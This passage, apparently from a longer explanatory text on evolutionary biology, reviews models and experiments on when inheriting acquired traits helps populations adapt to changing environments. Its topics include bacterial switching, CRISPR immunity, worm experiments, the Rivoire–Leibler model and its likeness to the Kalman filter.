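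Lachmann and Jablonka put classical mutation rates at one in 10,000 or lower, so an organism whose conditions flip every 20 generations needs a much faster form of heritable change. They point to pathogens, which have to cope with their hosts' defences. In strains of *E. coli* that infect the urinary tract, chemical marks on the DNA switch the production of hair-like surface fibres on and off, and descendants inherit the setting for a while. Because such a switch affects only one trait, it can change often without causing harmful mutations in the rest of the genome.

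Random switching is Darwinian, since it doesn't depend on what happened to the parent. Lachmann and Jablonka also modelled a Lamarckian version, in which the environment turns mismatched individuals into matched ones with probability *v* and their offspring inherit the result. Growth rises steadily as *v* approaches 1. When conditions flip every 20 generations, a directed response that works in only about one mismatched individual in 18 (*v* = 0.055) does as well as the best possible rate of random switching.

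According to Lachmann and Jablonka, even individuals that can respond to their environment benefit from inheriting a response if the conditions that favour it outlast a generation and responding afresh takes long enough to do harm. In the wet-and-dry model, that harm is the difference between 1 and *s*. If newborns could adjust instantly, *s* would be 1 and inheritance would bring no benefit, however persistent the conditions were.

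In *The adaptive advantage of phenotypic memory in changing environments* (1995), Oborny, Molnár, Jablonka and colleagues had already compared organisms that differ in how strongly they respond to current conditions. "Genetic" organisms almost always keep their inherited phenotype. "Plastic" organisms always switch to the phenotype that suits current conditions. "Carry-over" organisms sometimes switch and otherwise keep the phenotype they inherited. Any response takes time, so conditions can change again before it helps.

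When conditions changed at random with a probability of about one half, the carry-over organisms won, even against fully plastic ones. When changes were much rarer, the plastic organisms won, because the latest conditions were usually a good predictor of the next. When conditions reversed nearly every time, the plastic organisms were usually adapted to the previous conditions, and the genetic ones won. In strictly regular cycles, the plastic organisms did best unless conditions flipped every generation or every second one.

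The success of carry-over under random change is weaker evidence for the value of memory than it appears, because remembering past conditions cannot help when they don't predict future ones. Carry-over organisms won because their partial response left each lineage with a mixture of phenotypes, some of which suited whatever conditions came next. The other two types could not produce such a mixture in the model. Biologists call producing this kind of mixture *bet-hedging*, and the even split in the wet-and-dry model is an example.

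### Why very long-lasting conditions remove the advantage

In the wet-and-dry model, copying does better the longer conditions last. But long-lasting conditions also give natural selection time to adapt the inborn state, and maintaining the means of transmitting acquired traits may reduce growth. Suppose that after each change, a lineage relying on selection loses 1 unit more of logarithmic growth than a lineage that copies, and that maintaining the ability to copy reduces logarithmic growth by 0.02 units every generation. Copying then has a net benefit only if conditions change more often than once in 50 generations.

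Kronholm (2022), in *Evolution of anticipatory effects mediated by epigenetic changes*, tested this by letting several ways of coping compete in one simulation. An *anticipatory effect* is a change that parents make in their offspring to suit the conditions the offspring are likely to meet. The environment varied in a smooth wave, with each cycle lasting from 1 to 10,000 generations. Individuals could sense a cue whose reliability ranged from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (perfect).

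Each individual lived through five stages. In the first it could not sense anything, but it could adjust its phenotype using the cue its parent had sensed at the end of its life. In the second it could adjust once using its own cue, and in the remaining three it could keep readjusting. Populations could also evolve more variable offspring, or follow the environment through ordinary genetic change. An adjustment based on the parent's cue lowered fitness by 0.02, where a perfectly adapted individual had a fitness of 1.

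Anticipatory effects evolved consistently when conditions cycled over about 3 to 32 generations and the cue's reliability was at least 0.4. In faster cycles, conditions could change between the parent's last stage and the offspring's first. In slower cycles, parents and offspring lived in such similar conditions that the benefit did not outweigh the drawbacks, and in cycles of about 100 generations or more, populations mostly adapted genetically. With a cycle of about 32 generations and a reliability of 0.8, populations that could evolve anticipatory effects reached a typical fitness of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for populations that could not.

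That 5 percent advantage is enough for anticipatory effects to evolve, but only if the fitness penalty for adjustments is low. When Kronholm doubled the penalty, anticipatory effects did not evolve at all. With no penalty, they evolved under nearly all conditions, except when the cue was useless or when change was slow and the cue was poor. Varying the number of genes and the size of mutations raised the required reliability to about 0.6. The benefit is small because inherited information is useful only until offspring can sense conditions for themselves, which gives them better information. Kronholm suggests that this may explain why an earlier survey of experiments on plants and animals found mostly weak anticipatory effects.

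Kronholm's lower limit on cycle length does not appear in all models. Some models with two discrete states favour phenotypic memory even under very fast fluctuations. Kronholm attributes the difference to conditions in those models jumping between extremes instead of changing gradually. Kronholm's simulation resets every inherited mark after one generation, so it cannot show when effects lasting several generations would be useful.

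Persistence has to be measured in generations rather than years. A warm month is a small part of a tree's life but spans many generations of bacteria, so Kronholm expects anticipatory effects to be more common in short-lived organisms. Long gestation should make them rarer, because it lengthens the delay between the parent's cue and the offspring's birth. In the plant *Arabidopsis*, some marks acquired under salt stress pass through seeds but not through pollen. Pollen can travel much farther than seeds, so the father's surroundings are a poorer guide to the conditions the offspring will face.

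### Immunity to rare and common pathogens

Wet and dry generations are equally common in the simple model, but many real threats are rare and long-lasting, or common and brief. Mayer, Mora and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity of immune strategies explained by adaptation to pathogen statistics*, separated the two properties in a model of immunity. In each generation, an absent pathogen appears with probability *α*, and a present one disappears with probability *β*. The pathogen is present in a share *α*/(*α* + *β*) of all generations, which is its frequency. Its characteristic time, measured in generations, is

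−1/ln(1 − *α* − *β*).

If *α* is 0.008 and *β* is 0.072, the pathogen is present 10 percent of the time, its characteristic time is 12 generations, and an average outbreak lasts 14 generations. If *α* is 0.07 and *β* is 0.64, the pathogen is still present about 10 percent of the time, but its characteristic time is 0.8 generations and an average outbreak lasts fewer than two.

In the model, infection and defence each reduce the logarithm of the number of offspring, and a reduction of *c* multiplies that number by e^(−*c*). Infection without any defence gives a reduction of 3, which leaves 5 percent of the normal number of offspring. Defence makes infection less harmful, but a more effective defence also reduces offspring more when the pathogen is absent. A defence that has no effect on offspring when the pathogen is absent leaves an infected individual with 17 percent of the normal number.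 The most effective defence leaves 37 percent whether or not the pathogen is present.

A strategy also specifies how offspring gain or lose protection. The child of a protected parent loses the protection with probability *q*. The child of an unprotected parent gains it at random with probability *p*₀, and with an additional probability *u* if the pathogen is present. The ability to gain protection in response to the pathogen has its own cost of 0.1*u* + *u*² in every generation. Mayer and colleagues calculated the long-run growth rate over at least a million generations and searched for the combination of maintenance, *q*, *p*₀ and *u* that maximized it.

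| Pathogen | Best strategy | Natural counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Rare and brief | All inherit a defence that costs almost nothing until an infection activates it | Adaptive immunity in vertebrates |
| Frequent and brief | All inherit a defence that is always at full strength | Innate immunity |
| Frequent and long-lasting | Offspring gain and lose protection at random | Bacteria that switch the receptors used by viruses on and off |
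| Rare and long-lasting | Offspring gain protection only when the pathogen is present, pass it on, and sometimes lose it | CRISPR immunity in bacteria |

CRISPR is the clearest natural example of the Lamarckian inheritance described in the model. When a virus infects a bacterium, enzymes can cut out a short piece of the viral DNA, called a spacer, and insert it into the bacterium's genome. RNA copies of the spacer guide other enzymes to destroy any virus that carries the same sequence. The spacer is part of the genome, so descendants inherit the immunity.

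Duration matters because, in the model, an unprotected parent suffers the full harm of the infection and only its descendants benefit from the acquired protection. The long-lasting pathogen described above has a 93 percent chance of still being present in the next generation, but the brief one has only a 36 percent chance, so the protection often arrives too late. Frequency matters because maintaining protection reduces fitness. If the pathogen is rare, individuals protected at random would usually be maintaining a defence they did not need, so it is better to gain protection only after an infection. If it is frequent, many individuals should be protected in any case, and random gain achieves this without the loss of fitness that pathogen-induced gain entails. Between these regions, the best strategy combines random and pathogen-induced gain.

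In both strategies for long-lasting pathogens, *q* is above zero, so some offspring of protected parents are born without protection. These offspring do badly if the pathogen remains, but once it has gone they avoid the burden of maintaining protection. As in the rule *f* = *p*, the best rate of loss depends on persistence, and lineages keep their protection longer when the pathogen's characteristic time is longer.

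The results may explain why bacteria pass on acquired immunity while vertebrates mostly do not. A bacterium's descendants may face the same virus for many generations, whereas a viral strain is unlikely to last for even one vertebrate generation. Vertebrates instead inherit the ability to build defences, which each individual uses against the strains it meets.

The model's agreement with nature is qualitative. Mayer and colleagues did not measure how often real pathogens appear or how long they last, and they chose the formulas for fitness losses. When they tried other formulas, the boundaries moved but the regions kept the same order. The pattern held in populations of 1,000, but smaller populations tended to favour adaptive defences over CRISPR-like ones and to diversify their offspring more, which reduces the risk that every individual is unprepared for a change. Pathogens in the model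 come and go regardless of the hosts' immunity, but real viruses can evolve to escape it, which would shorten the useful life of inherited protection.

Acquiring immunity can also be dangerous in itself. Bradde, Mora and Walczak (2018), in *Cost and benefits of CRISPR spacer acquisition*, modelled bacteria that sometimes take a spacer from their own DNA instead of the virus's and die when their defences attack that DNA. In their example runs, only 1 percent of new spacers came from the virus. A colony that acquired spacers at a rate of 0.001 per hour died out before any member became immune, while a colony of the same initial size that acquired them at 0.02 per hour survived and eliminated the virus. Faster acquisition makes a useful spacer more likely but also kills more cells, which limits how high the best rate can be.

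### Experiments with worms

Dey, Proulx and Teotónio (2016), in *Adaptation to Temporally Fluctuating Environments by the Evolution of Maternal Effects*, tested what happens when conditions usually reverse. They bred the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* for 60 generations and controlled the embryos' oxygen supply. In the ancestral population, lack of oxygen halved the share of embryos that hatched, whatever conditions the mother had experienced. Embryos survive without oxygen by using glycogen, a sugar store that the mother provides. The worms lived in very salty conditions, so the more sugar a mother put into glycogen, the less she had to make a substance that protects against salt.

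Four populations alternated between normal and low oxygen almost every generation, so mother and offspring had only a 5 percent chance of experiencing the same conditions. Another eight had irregular sequences, in which that chance was 46 percent. The last four had 30 generations of low oxygen followed by 30 of normal oxygen. Every population spent half its generations in each condition, so the regimes differed only in the order of those conditions.

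In the alternating populations, mothers evolved to prepare their offspring for the opposite of what they had experienced. Mothers that had developed in normal oxygen put more glycogen into their eggs than their ancestors had, and more of their embryos hatched without oxygen. Mothers that had developed in low oxygen gave their embryos less. The populations' long-run fitness rose under the alternation they had evolved in but fell when low oxygen lasted for two generations in a row. These mothers passed on information about an acquired state without passing on the state itself, which selection favours when the chance that conditions persist into the next generation is below one half.

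Under constant low oxygen, the worms adapted without any such signal. They produced more offspring, whatever conditions their mothers had experienced. An inborn solution was enough because each condition lasted for 30 generations.

Theory predicted that mothers in the irregular populations would hedge their bets by varying the glycogen within their broods, but Dey and colleagues found no increase in this variation and no improvement in fitness over any pair of generations. In their simulation of the irregular regime, a gene for bet-hedging had reached a frequency of 91 percent by generation 60. They suggest that the ancestors may have lacked the necessary genetic variation, or that effects lasting more than two generations helped the worms instead.

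Bet-hedging also helps less than a reliable signal. If a mismatch halves fitness in the wet-and-dry model, a lineage split evenly between the two states grows 6 percent faster per generation than one with a fixed state. When conditions reverse 95 percent of the time, a lineage that signals the opposite state grows 37 percent faster than the fixed one. When Dey and colleagues drew 10,000 sets of fitness values at random, a gene for bet-hedging was only about a tenth as likely to take over a population as one for signalling. They also review an earlier experiment with the fungus *Neurospora crassa*, in which only 12 of 88 populations evolved the expected bet-hedging.

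As late as 2018, Lind and Spagopoulou noted in *Evolutionary consequences of epigenetic inheritance* that direct tests were lacking for the prediction that offspring should inherit the parental phenotype when conditions change slowly. Lind, Zwoinska and colleagues (2020) reported such a test in *Environmental variation mediates the evolution of anticipatory parental effects*. They moved a related worm, *Caenorhabditis remanei*, from 20°C to 25°C, a temperature new to it. Some populations stayed at 25°C for 30 generations or warmed towards it gradually. Others switched between the two temperatures every second generation, so a mother's temperature matched her offspring's only half the time.

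Worms from the predictable environments reproduced best at 25°C if their mothers had also lived at 25°C. The rapidly switching populations lost this dependence on the mother's temperature. Lind and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern in population growth, which also depends on how early the worms reproduce.

Even when conditions change predictably, a useful parental effect may fail to evolve, or may disappear. Dey and colleagues describe another experiment with *C. remanei*, in which larvae initially survived heat better if their parents had not been exposed to it. Heat in every other generation should have favoured that effect, but the worms lost it after about 20 generations. Dey and colleagues suspect that conflicts of interest between the sexes, or between parents and offspring, caused the loss. The worms in their own experiment reproduced by self-fertilization, which largely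 prevents such conflicts.

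## A general model with noisy traits and imperfect cues

In the wet-and-dry model, a newborn is either suited to current conditions or not. But many real traits vary by degree, and what parents acquire may include errors as well as improvements. Rivoire and Leibler built a model for such traits that covers Darwinian inheritance, Lamarckian inheritance and mixtures of the two.

### The equations

Let *x* be the trait value that best suits current conditions, measured from its long-run average. It moves from one generation to the next by the rule

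*x*ₜ₊₁ = *a* *x*ₜ + a random step.

The coefficient *a*, between 0 and 1, is the environmental persistence. If *a* is 0.9 and the optimum is now 2 units above average, the next generation's optimum will be 1.8 units above average, plus or minus the random step. If *a* is 0, each generation's optimum is independent of the last. The variance of the optimum over many generations, *V*, measures how widely it ranges. Raising *a* while keeping *V* the same makes the optimum cover the same range more slowly.

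An individual with trait value *p* has, on average,

e^(*r* − (*p* − *x*)²/2)

offspring. The number *r* sets how many a perfectly adapted individual has. An individual 1 unit from the optimum has 61 percent as many, and one 2 units away has 14 percent. Changing *r* shifts every scheme's growth rate by the same amount, so it does not affect the comparisons.

Each individual inherits a genotype *g*, develops a trait *p*, and passes a genotype *g*′ to its offspring:

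*p* = *θg* + *ρy* + developmental noise

*g*′ = *λg* + *ωp* + *κz* + transmission noise.

The cues *y* and *z* each equal the current optimum plus an error. Everyone in a generation receives the same cue, with the same error.

| Coefficient | What it controls |
|---|---|
| *θ* | How strongly the inherited genotype shapes the individual's trait |
| *ρ* | How strongly the individual adjusts its own trait to a cue |
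| *λ* | How much of the inherited genotype the individual passes on |
| *ω* | How much of its own trait, accidents included, it passes on |
| *κ* | How strongly a cue alters the transmitted genotype directly |

The earlier inheritance rule, *g* + *τ*(*p* − *g*), is the case in which *λ* = 1 − *τ* and *ω* = *τ*. With a germline barrier, *ω* and *κ* are both zero, so offspring receive only their parent's genotype and transmission noise, the model's counterpart of mutation.

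### How a population follows a moving optimum

In the simplest version, individuals use no cues, the trait equals the inherited genotype, and offspring inherit that genotype plus mutation. Suppose the trait values in the population form a bell curve with mean *m* and variance *v*. The number of offspring also follows a bell curve, centred on the optimum with a variance of 1. To find the traits of the parents of the next generation, weighted by their offspring, one multiplies the two curves. The product is another bell curve, whose mean is an average of *m* and *x* with weights 1/*v* and 1:

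(*m*/*v* + *x*) / (1/*v* + 1) = *m* + [*v*/(1 + *v*)](*x* − *m*).

Mutation has no preferred direction, so this is also the average genotype of the offspring:

*m*ₜ₊₁ = *m*ₜ + [*v*/(1 + *v*)](*x*ₜ − *m*ₜ).

The change in the mean is the selection term of the Price equation for this population. It depends on the variance: selection closes half the gap in a generation when the variance is 1, and none of it when the variance is 0. If the population's mean is 0, its variance is 1 and the optimum is 2, the next generation's mean will be 1. If *a* is 0.9, the optimum will have moved to 1.8 on average by then, so the population will still be 0.8 units behind.

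Selection also narrows the bell curve, reducing its variance from *v* to *v*/(1 + *v*), and mutation widens it again. If mutation adds *H* to the variance in each generation, the variance settles where *v*²/(1 + *v*) = *H*. For example, the variance stays at 1 if mutation adds 0.5 per generation.

### The costs of diversity and lag

Averaging the number of offspring over the whole population gives its growth factor, *W*. The logarithm is

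ln *W* = *r* − ½ ln(1 + *v*) − (*m* − *x*)²/(2(1 + *v*)).

The term ½ ln(1 + *v*) is the growth lost to diversity. Even when a varied population is centred on the optimum, most of its members are some distance from it. The last term is the growth lost because the population's mean trails the optimum. The long-run growth rate is *r* minus the time average of the sum of these two losses.

A population cannot reduce both costs at once, because the variation that lowers its growth also lets selection move it. Let *α* = 1/(1 + *v*), the share of the gap that remains after selection. In the long run, the average squared lag is

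2(1 − *a*)*V* / [(1 + *α*)(1 − *aα*)].

The following table applies these formulas to an optimum with a persistence of 0.9 and a variance of 4.

| Variance of the population | Cost of diversity | Cost of lag | Total | Growth factor, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 44% |
| 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 56% |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 50% |
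| 6 | 0.97 | 0.06 | 1.03 | 36% |

A variance of about 0.75 is best here. If the optimum never moved, a population already there would have no lag to reduce, and the best variance would be zero. This matches a broader expectation described by Draghi and Whitlock (2015). When the optimum is fixed, selection should reduce random differences in development until further reduction does more harm than good, but poorly adapted populations and fluctuating environments may favour more variability.

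### Variation that offspring do not inherit

Individuals can differ because they inherited different genotypes or because the same genotype developed differently. Developmental noise cannot move the genotype towards the optimum unless offspring inherit its results, but it can still hedge against uncertainty. Lacoste, Rivoire and Tourigny (2023), in *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty*, point out the parallel with financial theory, in which investors must also divide their money under uncertainty.

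Rivoire and Leibler calculated which mixture of mutation and developmental noise gives the highest long-run growth rate in a population with a germline barrier. When *a* is below one third, mutation never helps, because the optimum moves so erratically that a population following it would usually arrive too late. The best population then has a single unchanging genotype, with no developmental noise if *V* is below 1 and noise with a variance of *V* − 1 if *V* is above 1. For example, if *a* is 0 and *V* is 4, a noise variance of 3 makes the population grow 2.2 times as fast per generation as it would with no variation. McNamara, Dall and colleagues derived the same rule in *Detection vs Selection* for individuals that have no information about their surroundings.

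When the persistence *a* is above one third, heritable variation is beneficial once *V* exceeds 2(1 − *a*)/(1 + *a*). This threshold is 0.67 at *a* = 0.5 and 0.11 at *a* = 0.9, so following slow fluctuations is beneficial even when they are small. For developmental noise to help as well, *V* must exceed ¼[(1 + *a*)/(1 − *a*)]², which is 2.25 at *a* = 0.5 and 90 at *a* = 0.9. This second threshold rises with persistence because a population that can follow the optimum closely has little need for bet-hedging.

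### When a germline barrier is best

To find out when a barrier helps, Rivoire and Leibler let a parent's trait influence the genotype the parent transmits. The trait is the inherited genotype plus developmental noise, so every acquired change in this version is random rather than learned.

Passing on accidents can still help, because survival is evidence that they were useful. Suppose developmental noise has a variance of *D*. Among individuals that inherited the same genotype, those whose accidents brought them closer to the optimum leave more offspring. Weighted by offspring, their average trait is

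*g* + [*D*/(1 + *D*)](*x* − *g*).

With *D* = 1, accidents have moved successful parents, on average, half the distance to the optimum. A new mutation has no such advantage, because it reaches the offspring before selection has acted on it. If offspring inherit their parent's trait in full (*ω* = 1 and *λ* = 0), the population's mean moves by a share (*v* + *D*)/(1 + *v* + *D*) of the gap to the optimum in each generation. With a barrier, the share is only *v*/(1 + *v* + *D*).

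Feedback from trait to genotype also passes on random variation in the trait. Parents that inherited the same genotype still differ in their traits after selection, and these differences add *ω*²*D*/(1 + *D*) to the variance of the genotypes they transmit. Feedback raises the long-run growth rate only if the benefit of faster movement outweighs the harm from this added variance.

Rivoire and Leibler set *D* to 1 and searched for the values of *λ*, *ω* and *H* that maximized growth in environments with different *a* and *V*. The best *ω* fell to zero in two kinds of environment. In the first, successive states are uncorrelated, so a trait that happened to suit the parent's generation carries no information about what will suit the next. The best *λ* is then zero too, and offspring inherit nothing from the parent. The second kind hardly varies. Once a population has reached a nearly fixed optimum,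 its members acquire nothing useful to pass on, and feedback would transmit only developmental noise. The closest match to Weismann's scheme appears when persistence approaches 1 and *V* approaches zero. Offspring then inherit the parent's genotype, unaffected by the parent's trait.

The formulas above give the growth each scheme loses once the population has settled into its long-run pattern. In the table, *D* is 1, the population behind the barrier has its optimal amount of mutation, and the population with full feedback has no mutation.

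| Environment | Growth lost with a barrier | Growth lost with full feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The optimum never moves | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| The optimum is independent in each generation, with variance 1 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| The optimum moves slowly over a wide range (*a* = 0.9, *V* = 4) | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Full feedback makes the population grow about 10 percent faster per generation in the slowly moving environment and about 13 percent slower in the constant one. Inherited learning can still speed adaptation to constant conditions, because it helps while the population is approaching the optimum and slows growth once the population is near it. Suppose two populations, one with full feedback and one with a barrier, start 2 units from an optimum that never moves. Each has developmental noise with a variance of 1, a little mutation (*H* = 0.01), and the amount of variation it would keep in the long run.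 The population with feedback closes 62 percent of the gap in each generation, compared with 7 percent for the one with the barrier, and soon becomes far larger. Once both are near the optimum, however, the population with the barrier grows 11 percent faster per generation, and after about 60 generations it is larger.

Stable conditions therefore favour Lamarckian inheritance while a population is approaching its optimum, but may favour a barrier to such inheritance once the population reaches it. Offspring then inherit the best trait, so any difference between a parent's trait and its genotype is an error. The same reasoning applies to learning, although this version of the model does not include it.

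According to Rivoire and Leibler, a barrier should therefore benefit traits whose requirements never change, such as those controlled by housekeeping genes, which maintain basic cell functions. They note that in mice, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm erase many of the chemical marks on their DNA, while plants have no strict separation between germline and body. Organisms can therefore have a barrier or do without one, but these facts do not show that constant conditions caused the difference. An animal-wide barrier would also block changes in traits for which the model favours feedback.

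Feedback also requires developmental noise. McNamara and colleagues modelled offspring whose only cue is their mother's trait. If offspring copied it perfectly and developed without noise, everyone would soon have the same trait, which would then carry no information about the environment. Some noise is best in this case, even when *V* is below 1 and noise without inheritance would only do harm.

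Xue and Leibler, in *Evolutionary learning of adaptation to varying environments through a transgenerational feedback*, propose another use for letting a parent's trait influence its offspring. If each parent slightly raises the share of offspring that have its own trait, a lineage can gradually learn how often each type is needed, much as in the ancestral learning described earlier. This benefit comes from learning the environment's long-run statistics, so it does not appear in the moving-optimum model, where the schemes being compared are already tuned to those statistics.

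### Using a cue in the body or writing it into the genotype

An organism may sense its environment directly, whereas random accidents become informative only through selection. Rivoire and Leibler compared two uses of the same imperfect cue. Under plasticity, the cue changes the individual's own trait (*ρ*), and its effect ends with that individual. Under the Lamarckian alternative, the cue changes the genotype passed to offspring (*κ*) but doesn't affect the individual that received it. They chose the best coefficients for each version and repeated the comparison for eight combinations of mutation, developmental noise and cue error, with each variance set to 1 or 10. The environment's persistence mattered most, and as it rose, the Lamarckian use of the cue became the better choice.

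In a simplified case, cues are the only guide to the environment, and the optimum and the cue's error each have a variance of 1. An individual that uses the cue to set its own trait does best to move halfway from the average optimum to the value the cue indicates. The remaining error has a variance of one half, however persistent the environment is.

A lineage that writes cues into its genotype can combine many generations of readings, but each reading is at least one generation old when it takes effect. Let *e* be the error variance of the inherited estimate. Combining the estimate with a new cue reduces the variance to *e*/(1 + *e*). The environment then moves, leaving the offspring with an error variance of

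*a*²*e*/(1 + *e*) + 1 − *a*².

In the long run this equals *e*, which gives *e* = √(1 − *a*²). The error variance *e* is 0.87 when the persistence *a* is 0.5, 0.31 when it is 0.95, and 0.14 when it is 0.99. Writing cues into the genotype is therefore better only when *a* exceeds 0.87, because at lower values one new cue is more useful than any number of old ones.

The crossover differs in the full model, where selection also moves the genotype towards the optimum. *Informations in models of evolutionary dynamics* (Rivoire, 2015) corrected an error in the published formula for the full model's growth rate. The correction affects the exact position of the crossover but not the ordering at the extremes. If *a* is 0, last generation's cue is useless to offspring, so only plasticity can benefit from sensing. As *a* approaches 1, a lineage can average out the errors of more and more past readings,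 while plasticity still relies on one new reading.

Organisms can combine the two uses. McNamara and colleagues studied a closely related model in which offspring can use a cue they sense as juveniles and a cue their mother sensed as an adult. If the cues are equally accurate, the juvenile cue should get more weight because it is more recent. The best weight on the mother's cue rises with persistence and approaches the weight on the juvenile cue as persistence approaches 1. The juvenile cue contributes more to fitness when persistence is low, and both cues contribute substantially when it is high.

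In McNamara and colleagues' model, offspring also inherit the mother's cue, her trait, and a genetic value separately. Rivoire and Leibler's model combines these into one number, which makes it hard to distinguish what ancestors sensed from the effects of selection. Separating them shows that a juvenile cue and the mother's trait together raise fitness much more than either does alone, whereas a juvenile cue and the genetic value are partly interchangeable. When persistence is low, individuals with a juvenile cue do best to ignore the genetic value, even though they would have used it without the cue. The genetic value then becomes less informative, because selection can keep it matched to the environment only if it affects the trait.

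The value of a cue also depends on whether everyone receives the same error. An error shared by a whole generation misleads all its members in the same way, whereas if each individual makes its own error, some will be nearly right by luck, and this variation reduces the risk to the population. Rivoire calculated the difference for an environment in which only perfectly matched individuals survive and nothing is inherited. When the optimum and the error have equal variances, a shared cue adds 0.35 to the long-run growth rate, and individual readings of the same accuracy add 0.79.

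Individuals should also respond more strongly when each makes its own error in reading the cue than when all share the same error. In this example, the best response to a shared cue is 0.5 of the reading, which is the standard statistical estimate of the optimum, but with individual errors it rises to 0.62. The stronger response spreads individuals more widely and keeps their average closer to the true optimum. McNamara and colleagues likewise found that the best response lies between the statistical estimate and the full reading, and that no further random variation is needed.

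### The Kalman filter

An organism that both inherits and senses has to decide how far to trust each source. Engineers face the same problem when they track an aircraft by combining its last known position with a new but imprecise measurement. In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman published a method for this, now called the Kalman filter. It updates an estimate by the rule

new estimate = *λ* × old estimate + *κ* × new measurement.

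Rivoire and Leibler found that evolution leads to a rule of the same form when selection is perfect, so that only individuals exactly matched to the optimum survive. Every survivor's trait is then an exact record of the optimum in its own generation. Let *B* be the variance of the environment's random step and *C* the variance of the cue's error. The best weights are

*κ* = *B*/(*B* + *C*) and *λ* = *a*(1 − *κ*).

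Suppose that *a* is 0.9 and that *B* and *C* are both 1. The weight on the cue is then 0.5 and the weight on the inherited value is 0.45. If the parent survived at an optimum of 2, inheritance alone predicts 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for the offspring's generation. If the cue reads 3, the best estimate is

0.45 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.4,

halfway between 1.8 and 3. With a less accurate cue, for which *C* is 4, the weights are 0.72 for the inherited value and 0.2 for the cue, and the estimate is 2.04.

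The best strategy spreads the offspring's trait values around 2.4 with a variance of 0.5, which equals the remaining uncertainty about the optimum. The true optimum could be higher or lower than 2.4, and with perfect selection a lineage whose members were all alike would die out at the first error. Without a cue, the best strategy would spread trait values around 1.8 with a variance of 1. This matching of variance to uncertainty is the continuous counterpart of matching the fidelity of inheritance to persistence. Rivoire compares it to betting on horse races, where a gambler's capital grows fastest in the long run if the share bet on each horse equals its chance of winning.

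The weights make sense only if the cue concerns the environment that the offspring will meet. In the preprint of Rivoire and Leibler's paper, the formula instead pairs the parent's genotype with a cue about the environment the parent has just survived. With perfect selection, the survivor already carries an exact record of that environment, so the best weight for such a cue would be zero. Rivoire's later account makes the timing consistent by having each newborn combine its parent's type with a cue about its own generation. A cue about the parent's environment can still be useful when selection is imperfect, as in the comparison with plasticity, because survivors' traits then only roughly indicate the conditions they survived.

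The match with the Kalman filter also requires exact knowledge of the previous state. An engineer normally has only an estimate of where the aircraft was, so the filter gives more weight to the new measurement. With the numbers above, its long-run weights are 0.60 for the measurement and 0.36 for the old estimate, instead of 0.50 and 0.45. Perfect selection gives a lineage better information about the past than an ordinary tracking system has, but only by killing every individual that did not match the environment.

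Rivoire measures the value of information by how much it raises the long-run growth rate. In the example with *a* = 0.9 and both variances equal to 1, the cue alone raises the growth rate by 0.92 and inheritance alone raises it by 0.83. Together they raise it by 1.18, much less than the sum, because both carry information about the same optimum. Inheritance therefore adds only 0.26 for a lineage that already has this cue, and would add even less if the cue were more accurate.

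### What the model leaves out

Rivoire and Leibler's model leaves out the resources needed to erase acquired marks, suppress developmental noise, sense the environment and write what is sensed into a genotype. Since selection needs no such dedicated mechanisms, they decline to judge whether organisms do better to adapt by selection or by sensing the environment and passing on what they sense. Counting these resources can reverse a result, as doubling the penalty for adjustments did in Kronholm's simulation. Lamarckian transmission also needs an existing, reliable system of heredity, or the acquired change would soon be lost.

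The individuals in the model do not compete, cooperate or infect one another, and nothing they do affects how the optimum moves. These assumptions suit a trait that responds to temperature better than one that responds to an evolving virus. The individuals reproduce asexually, so offspring do not combine the genotypes of two parents. *Wanted*, a paper on how selection regulates biological noise, lists sexual reproduction and recombination among the mechanisms that increase variation between offspring.

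The general model also assumes that transmission noise is the same however fast individuals reproduce. *A Model of Epigenetic Inheritance Accounts for Unexpected Adaptation to Unforeseen Challenges* separates variation that arises before reproduction from variation that arises during it. In that paper's model, errors made during reproduction do more harm when reproduction is faster, which favours more faithful transmission.

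The growth formulas assume a population too large to die out by chance. In the earlier example with a persistence of 0.9, a *V* of 4 and a population variance of 0.75, the lag reaches 3 units about once in 300 generations. If perfectly adapted individuals have two offspring each, such a lag reduces the population to 12 percent of its size in one generation. A large population recovers, but a population of 100 would be left with about 12 members, and a second bad generation could eliminate it. Small populations may therefore need to avoid large lags even if doing so lowers their average growth. Noise has a further disadvantage for them because, as Draghi and Whitlock note, it makes reproductive success more uneven, which can reduce the number of individuals that effectively contribute to later generations and may slow adaptation.

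Finally, *a* is never negative, so an above-average optimum is never likely to be followed by a below-average one. The model therefore excludes environments like the alternating oxygen levels in Dey and colleagues' experiment.

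## How inheriting learned traits can erode the ability to learn again

In the wet-and-dry model, a mismatched newborn loses fitness once and then, if it survives, learns the right state. But an individual's starting point can also limit how much it can learn. If a lineage passes on everything its members learn, each generation starts at the latest solution, which may be a poor starting point for learning a different one.

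Suppose behaviour depends on a single number, which should be +1 in one condition and −1 in another, and an individual can change its number by at most 1.2 during its life. An individual born at 0 can reach either target. One born at +1 has nothing to learn in the first condition, but in the second it can only reach −0.2. Although 0 matches neither target, it is therefore a better starting point than +1 for a lineage that keeps meeting both conditions.

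A population can evolve that starting point only if offspring inherit it. Under Darwinian inheritance, individuals born near 0 succeed in both conditions and have offspring that are also born near 0. Under full Lamarckian inheritance, a parent born at 0 and a parent born at 0.5 both have offspring that start at +1 if they have learned +1. Selection then can't favor one parent's starting point over the other's, because neither is passed on.

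### Telling food from poison

Sasaki and Tokoro (1997), in *Adaptation toward Changing Environments*, compared the two kinds of inheritance in simulated agents that had to tell food from poison. A later review of their work describes the setup. Each item is a short string of bits, which an agent reads with a neural network of about 30 connections. The agent usually follows the network's output when it eats or discards the item, but occasionally goes against it at random. It starts with 500 units of energy, gains 10 by eating food and loses 10 by eating poison, and it adjusts its connection weights according to the result. Agents with more energy at the end of a generation are more likely to reproduce.

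Each of the 100 agents has genes that encode the weights it was born with. Darwinian parents pass on these genes, while Lamarckian parents first copy their final, learned weights into them. In both populations, the genes of two parents then recombine and mutate.

In the first experiment, three of the bits determine whether an item is food. Of the eight kinds of item they allow, the same four are always food and the other four are always poison. But agents meet only two kinds of food and two kinds of poison at a time, and the selection changes every 20 generations among six possible sets. Within each set, an agent can tell food from poison by comparing just two bits, neither of which is informative alone. An agent can therefore do well by learning a shortcut that works for the current set but fails for the next.

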